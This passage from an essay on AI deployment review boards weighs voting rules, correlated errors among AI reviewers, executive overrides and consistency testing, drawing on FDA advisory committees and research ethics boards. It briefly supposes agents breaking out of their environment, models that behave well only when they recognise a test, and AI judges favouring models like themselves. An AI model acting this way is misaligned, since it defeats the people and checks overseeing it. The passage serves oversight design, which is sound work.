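Under a default of refusal, a deployment stays off without a vote if its file lacks a required item, such as a test as long as the proposed run. This is most useful when board members are likely to make the same mistake, because anyone can check whether a test result is in the file. In the copying example, the two-objection board approves 16.5% of unsafe deployments. If the default stopped half of those, it would be worth having even if it also stopped another 20% of all safe deployments. The list of required items must be short and specific, or teams will submit token documents to satisfy it.

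### When an objection should lead to more evidence

When a test could settle a doubt about a deployment, refusing outright risks a much larger loss than running the test. Suppose a further test would catch 90% of unsafe deployments and wrongly fail 10% of safe ones, and that the loss from running it is a tenth of the loss from a false refusal. The table gives the expected loss from each response, by how many of the five members object.

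| Objections | Chance that the deployment is unsafe | Approve now | Test, then decide | Refuse now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4% | **0.18** | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Two | 3.3% | 1.64 | **0.36** | 0.97 |
| Three | 24.1% | 12.0 | 1.38 | **0.76** |

The board should ask for the test if two members object and refuse the deployment if three do. Adding the option to test to the two-objection rule cuts the expected loss per deployment from 0.327 to 0.205. If only one member objects, the test is not quite worth running, but a quicker one would be. A lone member should therefore be able to demand a check that takes an hour, but not one that takes two weeks.

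The board should respond to an objection by asking for more evidence only if the member who raised it can say what result would change their mind, and the deployment must stay off while the team gets that evidence. For example, a member might object that nobody has tried to break out of the environment. If the agent has already broken out and the team has no fix, the board should refuse. It should also refuse when no practical test could rule out the danger, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because asking for more evidence would only delay the refusal.

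The board also needs a rule for ending the inquiry. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Suen and colleagues, 2018) models committees that can keep deliberating before they decide. In its analysis, requiring more than a simple majority reduced the influence of impatient members and led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. An AI company's review board is likely to have impatient members. Ending the inquiry early should therefore take four votes, so that three members who want the AI model deployed can't cut it short.

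Endless testing is a danger too. In the model, balanced committees preferred to let a moderate chair control the deliberation rather than follow a rule such as unanimity. A deployment board's chair could set the test and a deadline, and the board could refuse by default if the team misses it. The team could apply again when it has the result.

### Whether AI reviewers add votes

Adding several language models to a board would help much less than their number suggests, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. A company may be tempted to add them because they can read a long file in minutes.

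Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice dataset, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

By a standard formula, *n* reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers. In the copying example, the correlation is 0.5, so the five human members are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent reviewers.

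*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. By a rougher estimate, ten people doing the same tasks were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

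Kohli's panel included some old models, but newer ones do no better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Each model picked the better answer more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent votes.

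Mixing strong and weak models raised the number of effective votes more than mixing models from different companies did. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A company would have to test a combination on examples with known answers before trusting it.

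None of these tasks resembles judging a deployment file. The overlap might be smaller there, or it might be larger because the models would all read the same account from the applicant.

An AI reviewer may also favour the model under review. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A company that asks its current model to review the next one may therefore be choosing the most lenient reviewer available.

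Giving AI reviewers votes could also let models that share a mistake overrule the people on the board. If five people and three models voted by majority, the models and two people could approve a deployment that the other three people opposed. Under a rule that lets any two objections block a deployment, two models that raised the same false alarm could block a safe one.

AI reviewers are more useful for finding things that people should check than for voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of questions. A board could have two or three dissimilar models search the file for missing tests and contradictions, then ask a named person to check each finding. The models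 would have no vote, and members would write down their own judgements before seeing the models' comments so that they didn't all copy them.

### Replacing the invented numbers

A company could estimate board members' error rates by giving them test files with known faults. It could also use the results to measure how often members make the same mistakes, which it needs to know to calculate the board's effective votes. Both measurements should use the members' sealed judgements, since discussion makes later judgements more alike.

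The share of deployments that are unsafe is harder to estimate. If 5% are unsafe, a board that reviews 40 files a year would see about two unsafe ones, and the company may not recognise either. Past incidents and near misses give a minimum for the share. The company could then compare the rules at shares of 2%, 5% and 10%. With the example's other inputs, a majority rule is best at 2%, and a two-objection rule is best at 5% and 10%.

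How many safe deployments are worth delaying to prevent one false approval is partly a value judgement, and the people waiting for the model shouldn't make it. The directors could set this ratio, counting harm to outsiders as well as the company's own losses. They should do so before a particular model is at stake, and set different ratios for different hazards if necessary. For example, a coding agent that might delete a week's work doesn't need the same rule as one that could break into a hospital's computer network.

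## What the decider may do with the board's verdict

A refusal stops a deployment only if the decider has to respect it. Before any particular model is under review, a company should therefore settle when the decider may go against the board's verdict and what they must do first. The FDA has always been free to go against its advisory committees, and researchers have counted how often it does.

### How often the FDA went against its panels

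*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA did next. The agency went against the panel 22% of the time. In three quarters of those cases, it took the more restrictive course after a favourable vote, so it appears more cautious than its advisers.

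That impression arises partly because panels vote yes much more often than no, which gives the FDA more yes votes to go against. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the agency departed from unfavourable recommendations almost as often (19%) as from favourable ones (23%). "Restrictive" seems to mean reluctant to act, since the FDA was also less likely than its panels to take safety measures.

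Disagreement with the panel was more common when its members were divided, and over safety actions than over approvals. Zhang and colleagues found no association between disagreement and media coverage, members' conflicts of interest or what public speakers told the panel. Deciders may treat a divided vote as permission to do what they already preferred, or divided votes may simply be more common in hard cases, where any two groups would disagree more often.

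In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency acted in line with 88% of the 298 votes they could compare with its decisions. For new drugs, the rate of agreement depends on how long after the vote one measures it. The last column leaves out eight early votes that were replaced by a later vote on the same drug.

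| Panel's vote on a new drug | FDA approved it within a year | FDA approved it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

After one year, the agency had followed yes votes and no votes about equally often. By the end, a third of the drugs that panels had voted against were on the market. Among the drugs it approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote.

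The FDA may have had new evidence by the time it gave many of those late approvals, so they may not have been overrides in the ordinary sense. But it usually didn't ask the panel to review that evidence. An AI company could easily do the same. If the board refuses to approve an agent in March and the team then runs better tests, the board should see the results before the agent starts work in September.

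Neither study measures partial overrides. Daval and colleagues could not systematically compare the uses the FDA approved with the uses the panels had in mind, so an approval much broader than the panel wanted could still count as agreement. Partial overrides may well be the most common kind inside a company. If a chief executive accepts the board's approval but drops its condition that someone be on duty overnight, the company's rules should treat that as an override.

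### Why agreement is not influence

An agreement rate of 88% does not by itself show that the FDA defers to its panels. Suppose that the FDA ignored its panels completely, and that agency and panel each read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other. They would both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time, which is between the rates in the two studies.

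Daval and colleagues mention this possibility and another, that the FDA may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. The agency chooses which drugs go to a panel, writes the questions and appoints temporary members for individual meetings. According to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, half of the voting members at 88 meetings were temporary. Their votes matched the FDA's decisions slightly more often than the permanent members' votes did (87.5% against 80.7%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

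The choice of cases could bias the agreement rate in either direction. If the FDA mostly consults panels about drugs that are hard to judge, the rate understates how often the FDA and its panels would agree in general. If the FDA consults them when it wants support, the rate overstates it. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that some FDA staff felt the agency held certain meetings for political cover.

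Detecting a panel's influence would require knowing what the agency thought before the vote. The record on RP1, a melanoma treatment, comes close to showing this. The FDA had rejected it twice, and agency scientists argued in July 2026 that its maker, Replimune, had not clearly shown that it worked. The panel disagreed by 10 votes to 3 (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). About a week later, the FDA approved it (Gardner, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*).

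Even here, the panel may not have changed anyone's mind. The commissioner and division head who oversaw the rejections had both left by then. Their successors chose to send disputed decisions to panels and may already have wanted to reverse this one.

### Four contested drugs

Eteplirsen is a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In April 2016 an FDA advisory panel voted 7 to 6 that the evidence did not support accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign that it will probably help. The agency's reviewers also opposed approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, overruled them. Ellis Unger, a senior official who sided with the reviewers, appealed, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock. The FDA approved the drug that September, causing an uproar (RAPS, *When FDA and advisory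 committees disagree*).

The one-vote margin made it easier for Woodcock to disagree with the panel, which had no part in the appeal. The appeal was a weak check because Califf chose to defer to Woodcock, whose judgement was in dispute. The FDA did well to publish the memos from both sides, so anyone can read why Woodcock approved the drug and why Unger thought it a mistake. Outsiders know less than this about any deployment decision at an AI company.

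**Aducanumab**, for Alzheimer's disease, had far less support. In November 2020 the panel considered whether the one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, but on a different ground. It reasoned that the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. At the November meeting, an FDA official had told the panel that the agency was not using amyloid in this way.

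Three panel members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, so its concern about the FDA's use of panels comes partly from someone the agency had overruled. In December 2022 the staff of two House committees called the approval process "rife with irregularities", citing the FDA's unusually close collaboration with the manufacturer, Biogen. The company and the FDA had written the panel's main briefing paper together, though it included a critical review by an agency statistician. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

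The new ground for approval later gained some support when lecanemab, a related drug that clears amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline in a trial. But the panel never had the chance to test it. Approvals against a negative vote were rare, with only six in six years according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*. A company should expect a decider who badly wants to overrule the board to look for a reason the board hasn't rejected. If the reason is new, the file should go back to the board.

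**AMX0035** is a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. In March 2022 an FDA panel voted 6 to 4 that one small trial and its follow-up had not established that the drug worked. The FDA extended its review and called the panel back in September. This time the agency asked whether the evidence was sufficient for approval, and told members they could consider the seriousness of ALS and the lack of other treatments. They voted 7 to 2 in favour, and the FDA approved the drug that month. In March 2024 a trial of 664 people found no benefit, and the manufacturer, Amylyx, withdrew the drug within weeks.

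The FDA asked this panel to vote again rather than overriding it, with more analysis from the company and a more permissive question. Daval and colleagues found eight such repeat votes from 2010 to 2021. Six changed a no to a yes and none did the reverse, largely because agencies and companies have little reason to reopen a favourable vote. An AI board should rehear a refused case only when the team can name new evidence, and the board should answer the same question as before.

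The drug's withdrawal went better than its approval. At the September meeting, an FDA official had asked Amylyx whether it would withdraw the drug if the larger trial failed, and the company said it would. An AI company can enforce such a promise automatically by setting an agent's permissions to expire on a fixed date unless a named test has succeeded.

In the case of **MDMA-assisted therapy** for post-traumatic stress disorder, the FDA followed its panel's advice. In June 2024 the panel voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show that the treatment was effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. Most participants could tell whether they had taken MDMA, so their expectations might have affected the results. In August the FDA declined to approve the treatment and asked for another trial. The agency's own scientists had raised much the same problems in the briefing paper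 before the panel met, so although any tally would count this case as agreement, the FDA might well have declined without a vote.

### When the decider stops asking

All four panels got to vote, but since 2012 the FDA has increasingly avoided disagreement by holding fewer meetings. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. An earlier study they cite found that the share of new drugs that went to a panel before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

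In 2025 the decline became policy. The agency's committees met only 14 times in total that year, according to Lawrence. George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, told KFF Health News that panels on individual drugs were "redundant" because the agency had begun publishing its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that a panel can affect a decision, whereas a rejection letter explains it afterwards. The letters also cover only rejections, so they would not have explained the approval of aducanumab.

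The FDA turned to "expert panels" in place of committees, including panels on menopause treatments and antidepressants. *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) summarises an article by Daval and Kesselheim on how these panels work. Panellists appear once, give short talks and do not deliberate on questions from the agency. The law on advisory committees applies to groups that give collective advice, so the FDA may avoid it by collecting individual opinions, though Daval and Kesselheim doubt that a court would accept this. But a rule about consultation does little if nobody can enforce it, and Genevieve Kanter, who studies the committees, told Craven that hardly anyone has enough to gain from suing.

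The FDA also went against a larger share of the panel votes it did hold in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a count by the investment bank Jefferies, in which the agency disagreed with 3 of 7 panels that year, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. This is weak evidence of a change, because at the old rate three or more disagreements in seven would happen about 9% of the time.

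The FDA resumed panels on individual drugs in April 2026, after a gap of nine months. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end* links the revival to new leaders, including the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas. In July 2026, a panel voted 9 to 3 against Capricor on its cell therapy for Duchenne, as Fidler reports. An official had cancelled an earlier panel on it in 2025, and the FDA then rejected the therapy.

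In November the FDA rejected the therapy again. According to Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, the agency accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of the blinding that should have hidden who got the treatment. The decision matched the panel's vote, but those violations could have led to a rejection regardless.

The FDA is convening panels on individual drugs again, though it could stop as easily as it restarted. The committee that reviewed Capricor's therapy had only four standing members shortly before the meeting, and the agency had until two days beforehand to name everyone who would attend. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new committee members, which career staff used to do. The agency has renewed the cancer drug committee's charter until September 2028 (FDA's *Advisory Committee;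 Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal*), but the charter doesn't require it to call meetings. In December 2026, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that Diamantas was about to leave.

### The one-way rule

IRBs don't depend on goodwill in this way. An institution's officials can stop research that the IRB approved, but they can't approve research that it refused. They also can't get around the board by cancelling its meetings, because research that needs its approval can't start without it.

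The example board from the discussion of decision rules, which refuses a deployment if two of its five members object, helps show why the direction matters. The invented numbers are the same as before, with a false approval 50 times as bad as a false refusal. Suppose the decider judges exactly as well as one member, makes mistakes independently of the board, and acts on their own judgement wherever the rules allow.

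| What the decider may do | Unsafe deployments that go ahead | Safe deployments stopped | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the board's verdict is final | 3.1% | 26.3% | 0.327 |
| Stop what the board approved | 0.9% | 41.0% | 0.413 |
| Approve what the board refused | 32.2% | 5.3% | 0.854 |
| Ignore the board | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.940 |

The board loses most of its value if the decider can approve deployments it refused. Letting the decider only stop deployments adds some delay, but the harm is modest and falls mostly on the company. In practice the delay would be smaller than in the table, since a chief executive who wants to deploy a model will seldom stop it. The power to stop a deployment is still worth keeping because the decider may learn of a problem soon after the board votes.

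The example also supports letting the decider override a refusal, but only if the decider's opinion is as honest as a member's. Suppose exactly two members object, and an impartial decider studies the file and sees no danger. The chance that the deployment is unsafe is then about 1.3%, below the 2% at which refusal becomes worthwhile, so approval is the better choice. A chief executive who wants to protect a launch is unlikely to meet the honesty condition. A decider with a good argument can instead put it to the board and ask for another vote.

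### Options for a company

In the simplest arrangement, the board only advises, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. One person makes the decision and answers for it, which is harder to arrange when a committee can block a decision. The decider can also weigh things the board doesn't judge, such as the benefits of the deployment. But an executive can ignore the advice without facing consequences and, if the board meets in private, without outsiders noticing.

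A decider who must give written reasons for overriding the board still makes the final decision. Writing the reasons takes perhaps an hour and gives the directors something to question. The requirement will deter careless overrides more than determined ones. The FDA gave reasons for approving aducanumab against its advisory committee's advice, but those reasons were flawed.

A one-way veto, modelled on the Common Rule, is the only one of these arrangements that stops executives from deploying a model the board has refused, however much they want it. It suits dangers to people outside the company, which the decider has the least incentive to take seriously. It also slows the company down, and an overly cautious board can delay useful work for months because nobody can overrule it.

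The most serious objection to a veto is that it gives executives a reason to weaken the board, since they can't ignore it as they could an adviser. They might pack it with friendly members or withhold cases from it. The health secretary's replacement of the entire federal vaccine committee shows that packing can happen within days. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) raises a milder version of the same worry, reporting that seven members of the panel that considered wider use of peptides had ties to peptide businesses.

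Either tactic would make the example board much less effective at stopping unsafe deployments. If executives filled two of its five seats with people who never object, the share of unsafe deployments it approved would rise from 3.1% to 21.6%. If they kept the board intact but let one deployment in five skip it, 22.5% of unsafe deployments would go ahead, and probably more, since people are unlikely to hide the safest cases from a board.

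Starving the board, for example by cancelling its meetings, is easier to prevent than packing it. If the company's systems block any deployment that lacks a valid approval number, executives can't get a model deployed by cancelling a meeting. They could still claim that a new use isn't a deployment, so the chair should be able to call in any case for review. Preventing packing requires the protections that keep the power to appoint and remove members away from the decider. None of these measures protects a veto from a chief executive who also controls the directors.

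An appeal to the board of directors addresses the opposite danger, a review board that refuses too much. Directors usually have the legal power to change an internal body's rules, so they could undo a veto anyway, and an open procedure is better than a quiet change to the charter. The eteplirsen dispute shows why the person hearing an appeal should not simply defer to the executive who lost. Directors may also have little technical knowledge of their own, and they rely heavily on executives for information, as OpenAI's directors did when they asked which enhancements to GPT-4 the joint safety board had approved.

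The best arrangement for most companies is probably a review board veto that binds executives but can be appealed to directors who hold no management job. The directors would read the same file as the review board, along with any dissents, and hear from the board's chair without executives in the room. The deployment would stay on hold until they decided. They could overturn a refusal only by a recorded vote with written reasons, and they would have to send any new evidence back to the review board first. This is weaker than an IRB's veto, because the directors can still approve the deployment. No study has tested this arrangement at an AI company.

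Emergencies need an exception. The FDA's rules let a doctor give a patient an experimental treatment once without an IRB's approval if the patient's life is in danger and there is no time to get it. The doctor must report the use within five working days, and the IRB must review any further use. Similarly, a company under cyberattack might immediately need an unapproved model to find the security flaw being exploited. The head of security could allow that single use for, say, 24 hours, and would have to notify the review board at once. A product launch deadline would not count as an emergency.

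### The override record

A company needs a standard record of every departure from the board's verdict. Under a veto, the record covers emergency uses and refusals that the directors lift, and under an advisory system it covers anything the chief executive approves against the board's advice. Under either system, it should also cover conditions that someone drops or loosens. The deadlines below are illustrative.

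| Entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Who | The person who made the decision, everyone they consulted, and any bonus or target that depends on the deployment |
| What | The board's verdict and vote count, and exactly what the override permits that the board did not |
| Why | An answer to each objection, stating whether the decider disputes the facts, disputes the risk rating, or accepts the risk |
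| Evidence | Every document the decider relied on, with a mark against anything the board had not seen |
| Who is told, and when | Review board members and directors before the model is switched on; outside assessors within two working days; staff who work with the model within a week |
| End date | When the override lapses, and which events would end it sooner |

The "why" entry matters most. "I think the monitoring works" is a testable claim, and the override should end if a test shows otherwise. "I accept that the monitoring may fail" is a judgement about how much risk to impose, often on people outside the company, and the directors should know that an executive has made it for them. A general statement that the benefits outweigh the risks would leave unclear which of these the decider meant.

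A mark in the evidence entry should normally stop the override. If the decider has a test result the board hasn't seen, the board can vote again within a day or two.

Directors need to hear about an override before the model is switched on, because afterwards they can only limit the damage. If an emergency makes that impossible, the head of security should tell them as soon as the model starts work. Outside assessors can be told slightly later. The company could also publish how many verdicts its board issued each year and how many were overridden, without revealing anything about an unreleased model.

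The number of overrides will still be weak evidence of the board's influence, for the same reason that the FDA's agreement rate is. A company can measure that influence in a way that outsiders could not at the FDA. Before learning the verdict, the decider writes down what they would do and gives the note to the board's secretary, who keeps it sealed. After a year, the directors compare the notes with the verdicts and the final decisions. If the decider had planned to approve ten deployments that the board then refused, and eight of them did not go ahead, the board changed eight decisions. If the decider's notes always matched the verdicts, the board changed none, even though the agreement rate was perfect. The decider could game this by recording the verdict they expect instead of their own view, and writing a view down may make it harder to abandon. The directors should therefore use the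 notes only to judge the process, and never to reward or punish the decider for changing their mind.

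## Testing whether the board is consistent and right

A company can use the decider's sealed notes to tell whether the board changes decisions, but not whether it improves them. To find that out, the company has to measure the board's consistency and accuracy separately. It can test consistency by comparing two verdicts on the same file, but to test accuracy, someone has to know the right verdict.

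### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two panels judge the same 40 files without seeing each other's verdicts.

| | Second panel approves | Second panel refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First panel approves | 30 | 4 |
| First panel refuses | 4 | 2 |

The panels agree on 32 of the 40 files, or 80%. But each panel approves 34 files, or 85%, so much of this agreement could arise by chance. If each approved 85% of files at random, both would approve 72.25% of them and both would refuse 2.25%, so they would agree 74.5% of the time.

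Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is the panels' agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (80 − 74.5) / (100 − 74.5), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The score is low because the panels disagree about what to refuse. The first panel refused six files, and the second approved four of those. A team refused by the first panel would have had a two-in-three chance of approval from the second.

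Kappa also depends on how often the panels approve. If both had approved 16 files, both had refused another 16, and each had approved four that the other refused, they would still agree on 80%. But chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.60. A company should therefore publish the four counts alongside kappa, and shouldn't compare its kappa with that of a board that refuses far more or far less often.

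### Tests of British ethics committees

A company could copy the test in which the three British committees agreed on 11 of 18 applications. For each application, one committee took the lead, and its letter went to the applicant. The other two received the same application among their ordinary work, not labelled as a test, though members may sometimes have guessed. *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making* reports a kappa of 0.286. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so the committees' true agreement could have been anywhere from no better than chance to fairly strong.

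In ten of the 11 agreements, all three committees gave a "provisional" verdict, asking for changes or more information. Six applications were refused by at least one committee, but only one was refused by all three. As in the invented example, the committees agreed least about refusals.

England's Health Research Authority, which oversees the health service's ethics committees, has run larger exercises in which many committees review the same application. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises and from a similar test by a team of medical researchers. The chance of disagreement in the table is calculated from the published verdicts, based only on whether each committee refused the application.

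| Application | Committees | Final verdicts | Chance that two committees disagree | Average share of a committee's points that most committees raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51% | 23% |
| A sleep box for babies who share their parents' bed | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 39% | 35% |
| Withholding feeds from premature babies around transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 41% | 32% |

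In the first two exercises the committees knew they were being compared, which seems to have led some to raise unusually many points and others unusually few. They also couldn't question the researchers, who might have settled some of their concerns.

In the third test, researchers acted as "mystery shoppers". They submitted a real trial to 12 committees, which treated it as ordinary work, and answered the committees' questions in person or by phone. Ten committees asked for written responses, and eight of those then approved the trial. All three committees that refused the trial objected to enrolling babies unless their parents opted out, a feature the researchers had decided in advance to defend. Talking with the applicant resolved many of the committees' doubts but not this disagreement of principle. A company that tests its board using only written submissions will probably find more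 disagreement than its real meetings produce.

The last column of the table measures whether committees noticed the same things. Only one of the 47 reviews consisted mostly of points that most other committees had also raised. Many of the unshared points were minor. In the herbal medicine exercise, 37 of the 130 themes concerned the information sheet for patients. But under this measure, a point that only one committee raised counts as inconsistency, even if it was the most important of all. A company using the same method should have someone read the unshared points and separate hazards that the other committees missed from trivia.

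Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why similar discussions ended in different verdicts. A deployment board would leave much better evidence if it recorded a rating and a reason for each hazard.

### Three tests a company can run

After teams submit their files, the secretary picks some at random and sends each to a second panel of trained alternates as well as to the board. Neither group learns the other's verdict until both have finished. If they disagree, the deployment waits while the board hears the second panel's reasons. This lets the company measure how consistent its reviews are and gives it a chance to catch a mistaken approval before the deployment does any damage.

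About a year after a verdict, the secretary changes the names, dates and other details that don't affect the risk, then resubmits the file to see whether the board reaches the same verdict. The secretary should choose files that the board judged under its current criteria, because a different verdict under new criteria might be correct. Members will recognise some of the files, especially in a small company. They should say so afterwards, and the company should exclude those results.

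Giving a board a file with a planted flaw gives evidence about its accuracy as well as its consistency, because the person who planted the flaw knows that the board should refuse. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran a test of this kind with a medical device it had invented. According to Kutz, one institutional review board (IRB) approved the device, and a member of another called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

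The GAO's investigators couldn't answer the stricter IRBs' questions. A company can avoid that problem by planting a flaw in a real file, with the help of the team that wrote it. An outside assessor might replace an eight-hour test with a one-hour test, or remove the record of a monitoring failure. The team then answers the board's questions as if the altered file were real, and submits the true version after the verdict. The approval number for the altered file must not authorize anything.

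Members should know that the company plants test files, but not when. Some of these files should be sound, because otherwise a board that refused everything would pass. The company also needs to check the board's reasons. If the planted flaw is a missing test and the board refuses the file over its wording, it has not caught the flaw.

Planted files can't test whether the board would notice dangers that nobody has thought of. If assessors always remove a test result, members will learn to look for missing results and may get no better at noticing anything else. Drawing the flaws from recent incidents and near misses would help keep them varied.

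### When the board sees few files

A deployment board might review only forty files in a year. Even if a second panel read all of them, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.22 would run from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the company would not know whether its two panels agreed more often than chance would predict.

Planted files have the same problem. In the earlier example of a five-member board, refusing a deployment on two objections caught 96.9% of unsafe deployments, while majority rule caught 83.7%. A board with the 96.9% rate would catch all ten planted flaws 73% of the time, and a board with the 83.7% rate would do so 17% of the time. A perfect score on ten files is therefore encouraging but far from conclusive. If the board catches eight of the ten, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

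The company can learn more from each test by choosing which files the second panel reads. Panels disagree most about refusals, but if the board refuses 15% of its files, a random sample of eight will contain only about one. The second panel could instead read every refusal, every approval that drew an objection, and a few unanimous approvals. The company would then have to correct for the extra difficult cases when calculating an overall rate of disagreement.

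Members' sealed judgements also add data, since five members judging ten planted files provide 50 judgements, although these count for less than 50 independent ones because members tend to make the same mistakes. Several companies could also share a set of planted files, with confidential details removed, and combine their results. Until there are more results, companies will learn most from working out why each disagreement happened. If one panel approved an agent because it assumed that someone would be on duty overnight, the company can fix the file template without a statistical analysis.

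### Using one board for everyone

American regulators took another approach to inconsistent IRBs by having fewer of them review the same study. A National Institutes of Health policy to this end took effect in January 2018. The Common Rule now also requires American institutions collaborating on a study to rely on one IRB for the part carried out in the United States, with some exceptions (eCFR, *Cooperative Research*). FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a similar requirement for research the agency regulates.

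Central review has often been faster, but not always. In a trial of flu vaccines for heart patients, approval took an average of 81 days at sites that relied on a central IRB and 121 days at other sites, according to IFP, a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their IRB. But the sites that relied on the central IRB also reported higher initial costs and more administrative work. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a study in which the first hospital waited 11 months for approval through a shared IRB and later ones waited about a month. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* (Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues, 2023) reports that in another study with a single IRB, approval took 103 days longer at sites affiliated with major research universities than at other sites.

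Many hospitals kept reviewing the studies themselves. At a workshop of people from 47 organisations, participants complained that some institutions repeated almost the whole review (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023, *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*). The institutions had a reason to check, because they remained responsible for research on their premises. Lead researchers had to relay messages between the central IRB and every site, often without training or extra staff. For simple, low-risk studies, which most local IRBs approve in under two weeks, single IRB review could take more work than local review.

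There is much less evidence on whether central boards judge better. Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years of Central IRB review*, describe the IRB that has overseen a network of stroke trials since 2014. They report clearer forms, better software and a standard agreement for hospitals, and conclude that the board became more efficient while still protecting participants. Those changes improved administration, and the conclusion comes partly from people at the university that runs the board. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, from another research network, criticises judging central review by efficiency alone.

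Central review can also lose local knowledge. Participants in the workshop that Green and colleagues describe warned that a distant IRB might approve a study that breaks a state's law, or not realise that the "standard" treatment in a trial is unusual at one of the hospitals.

The National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies* offers a reason why a single board looks more consistent. Laura Stark, who studies how IRBs decide, found that members rarely applied broad rules and mostly compared a new study with cases their own board had already decided. Each board had a different set of cases. A central board has only one set, so the contradictions between hospitals disappear, but its past decisions may still be wrong. Pearl O'Rourke, who served on a central IRB, thought central review might improve quality, depending on how good the central board was.

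Suppose 30 hospitals each have an IRB that misses a certain flaw 30% of the time. If the IRBs work independently, about nine hospitals will start the flawed study and 21 will refuse it, and somebody will probably ask why they disagree. If one equally good IRB decides for all 30, there is a 70% chance that no hospital starts the study and a 30% chance that every hospital does. The expected number of hospitals running the study is nine in both cases, but with a single IRB there is no disagreement that might reveal the flaw.

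An AI company with one deployment board is in the same position as those 30 hospitals with their central IRB, so it has to send some files to a second panel to see whether the two disagree.

A company could also make verdicts consistent by replacing judgement with a formula. Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019) warn in *Should the Decisions of Institutional Review Boards Be Consistent?* that such a process guarantees consistency but leaves out many morally important factors. A formula that approved every agent with a passing test score would have a kappa of 1 even if some of those agents had learned to recognise the test.

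### What is known about IRBs' accuracy

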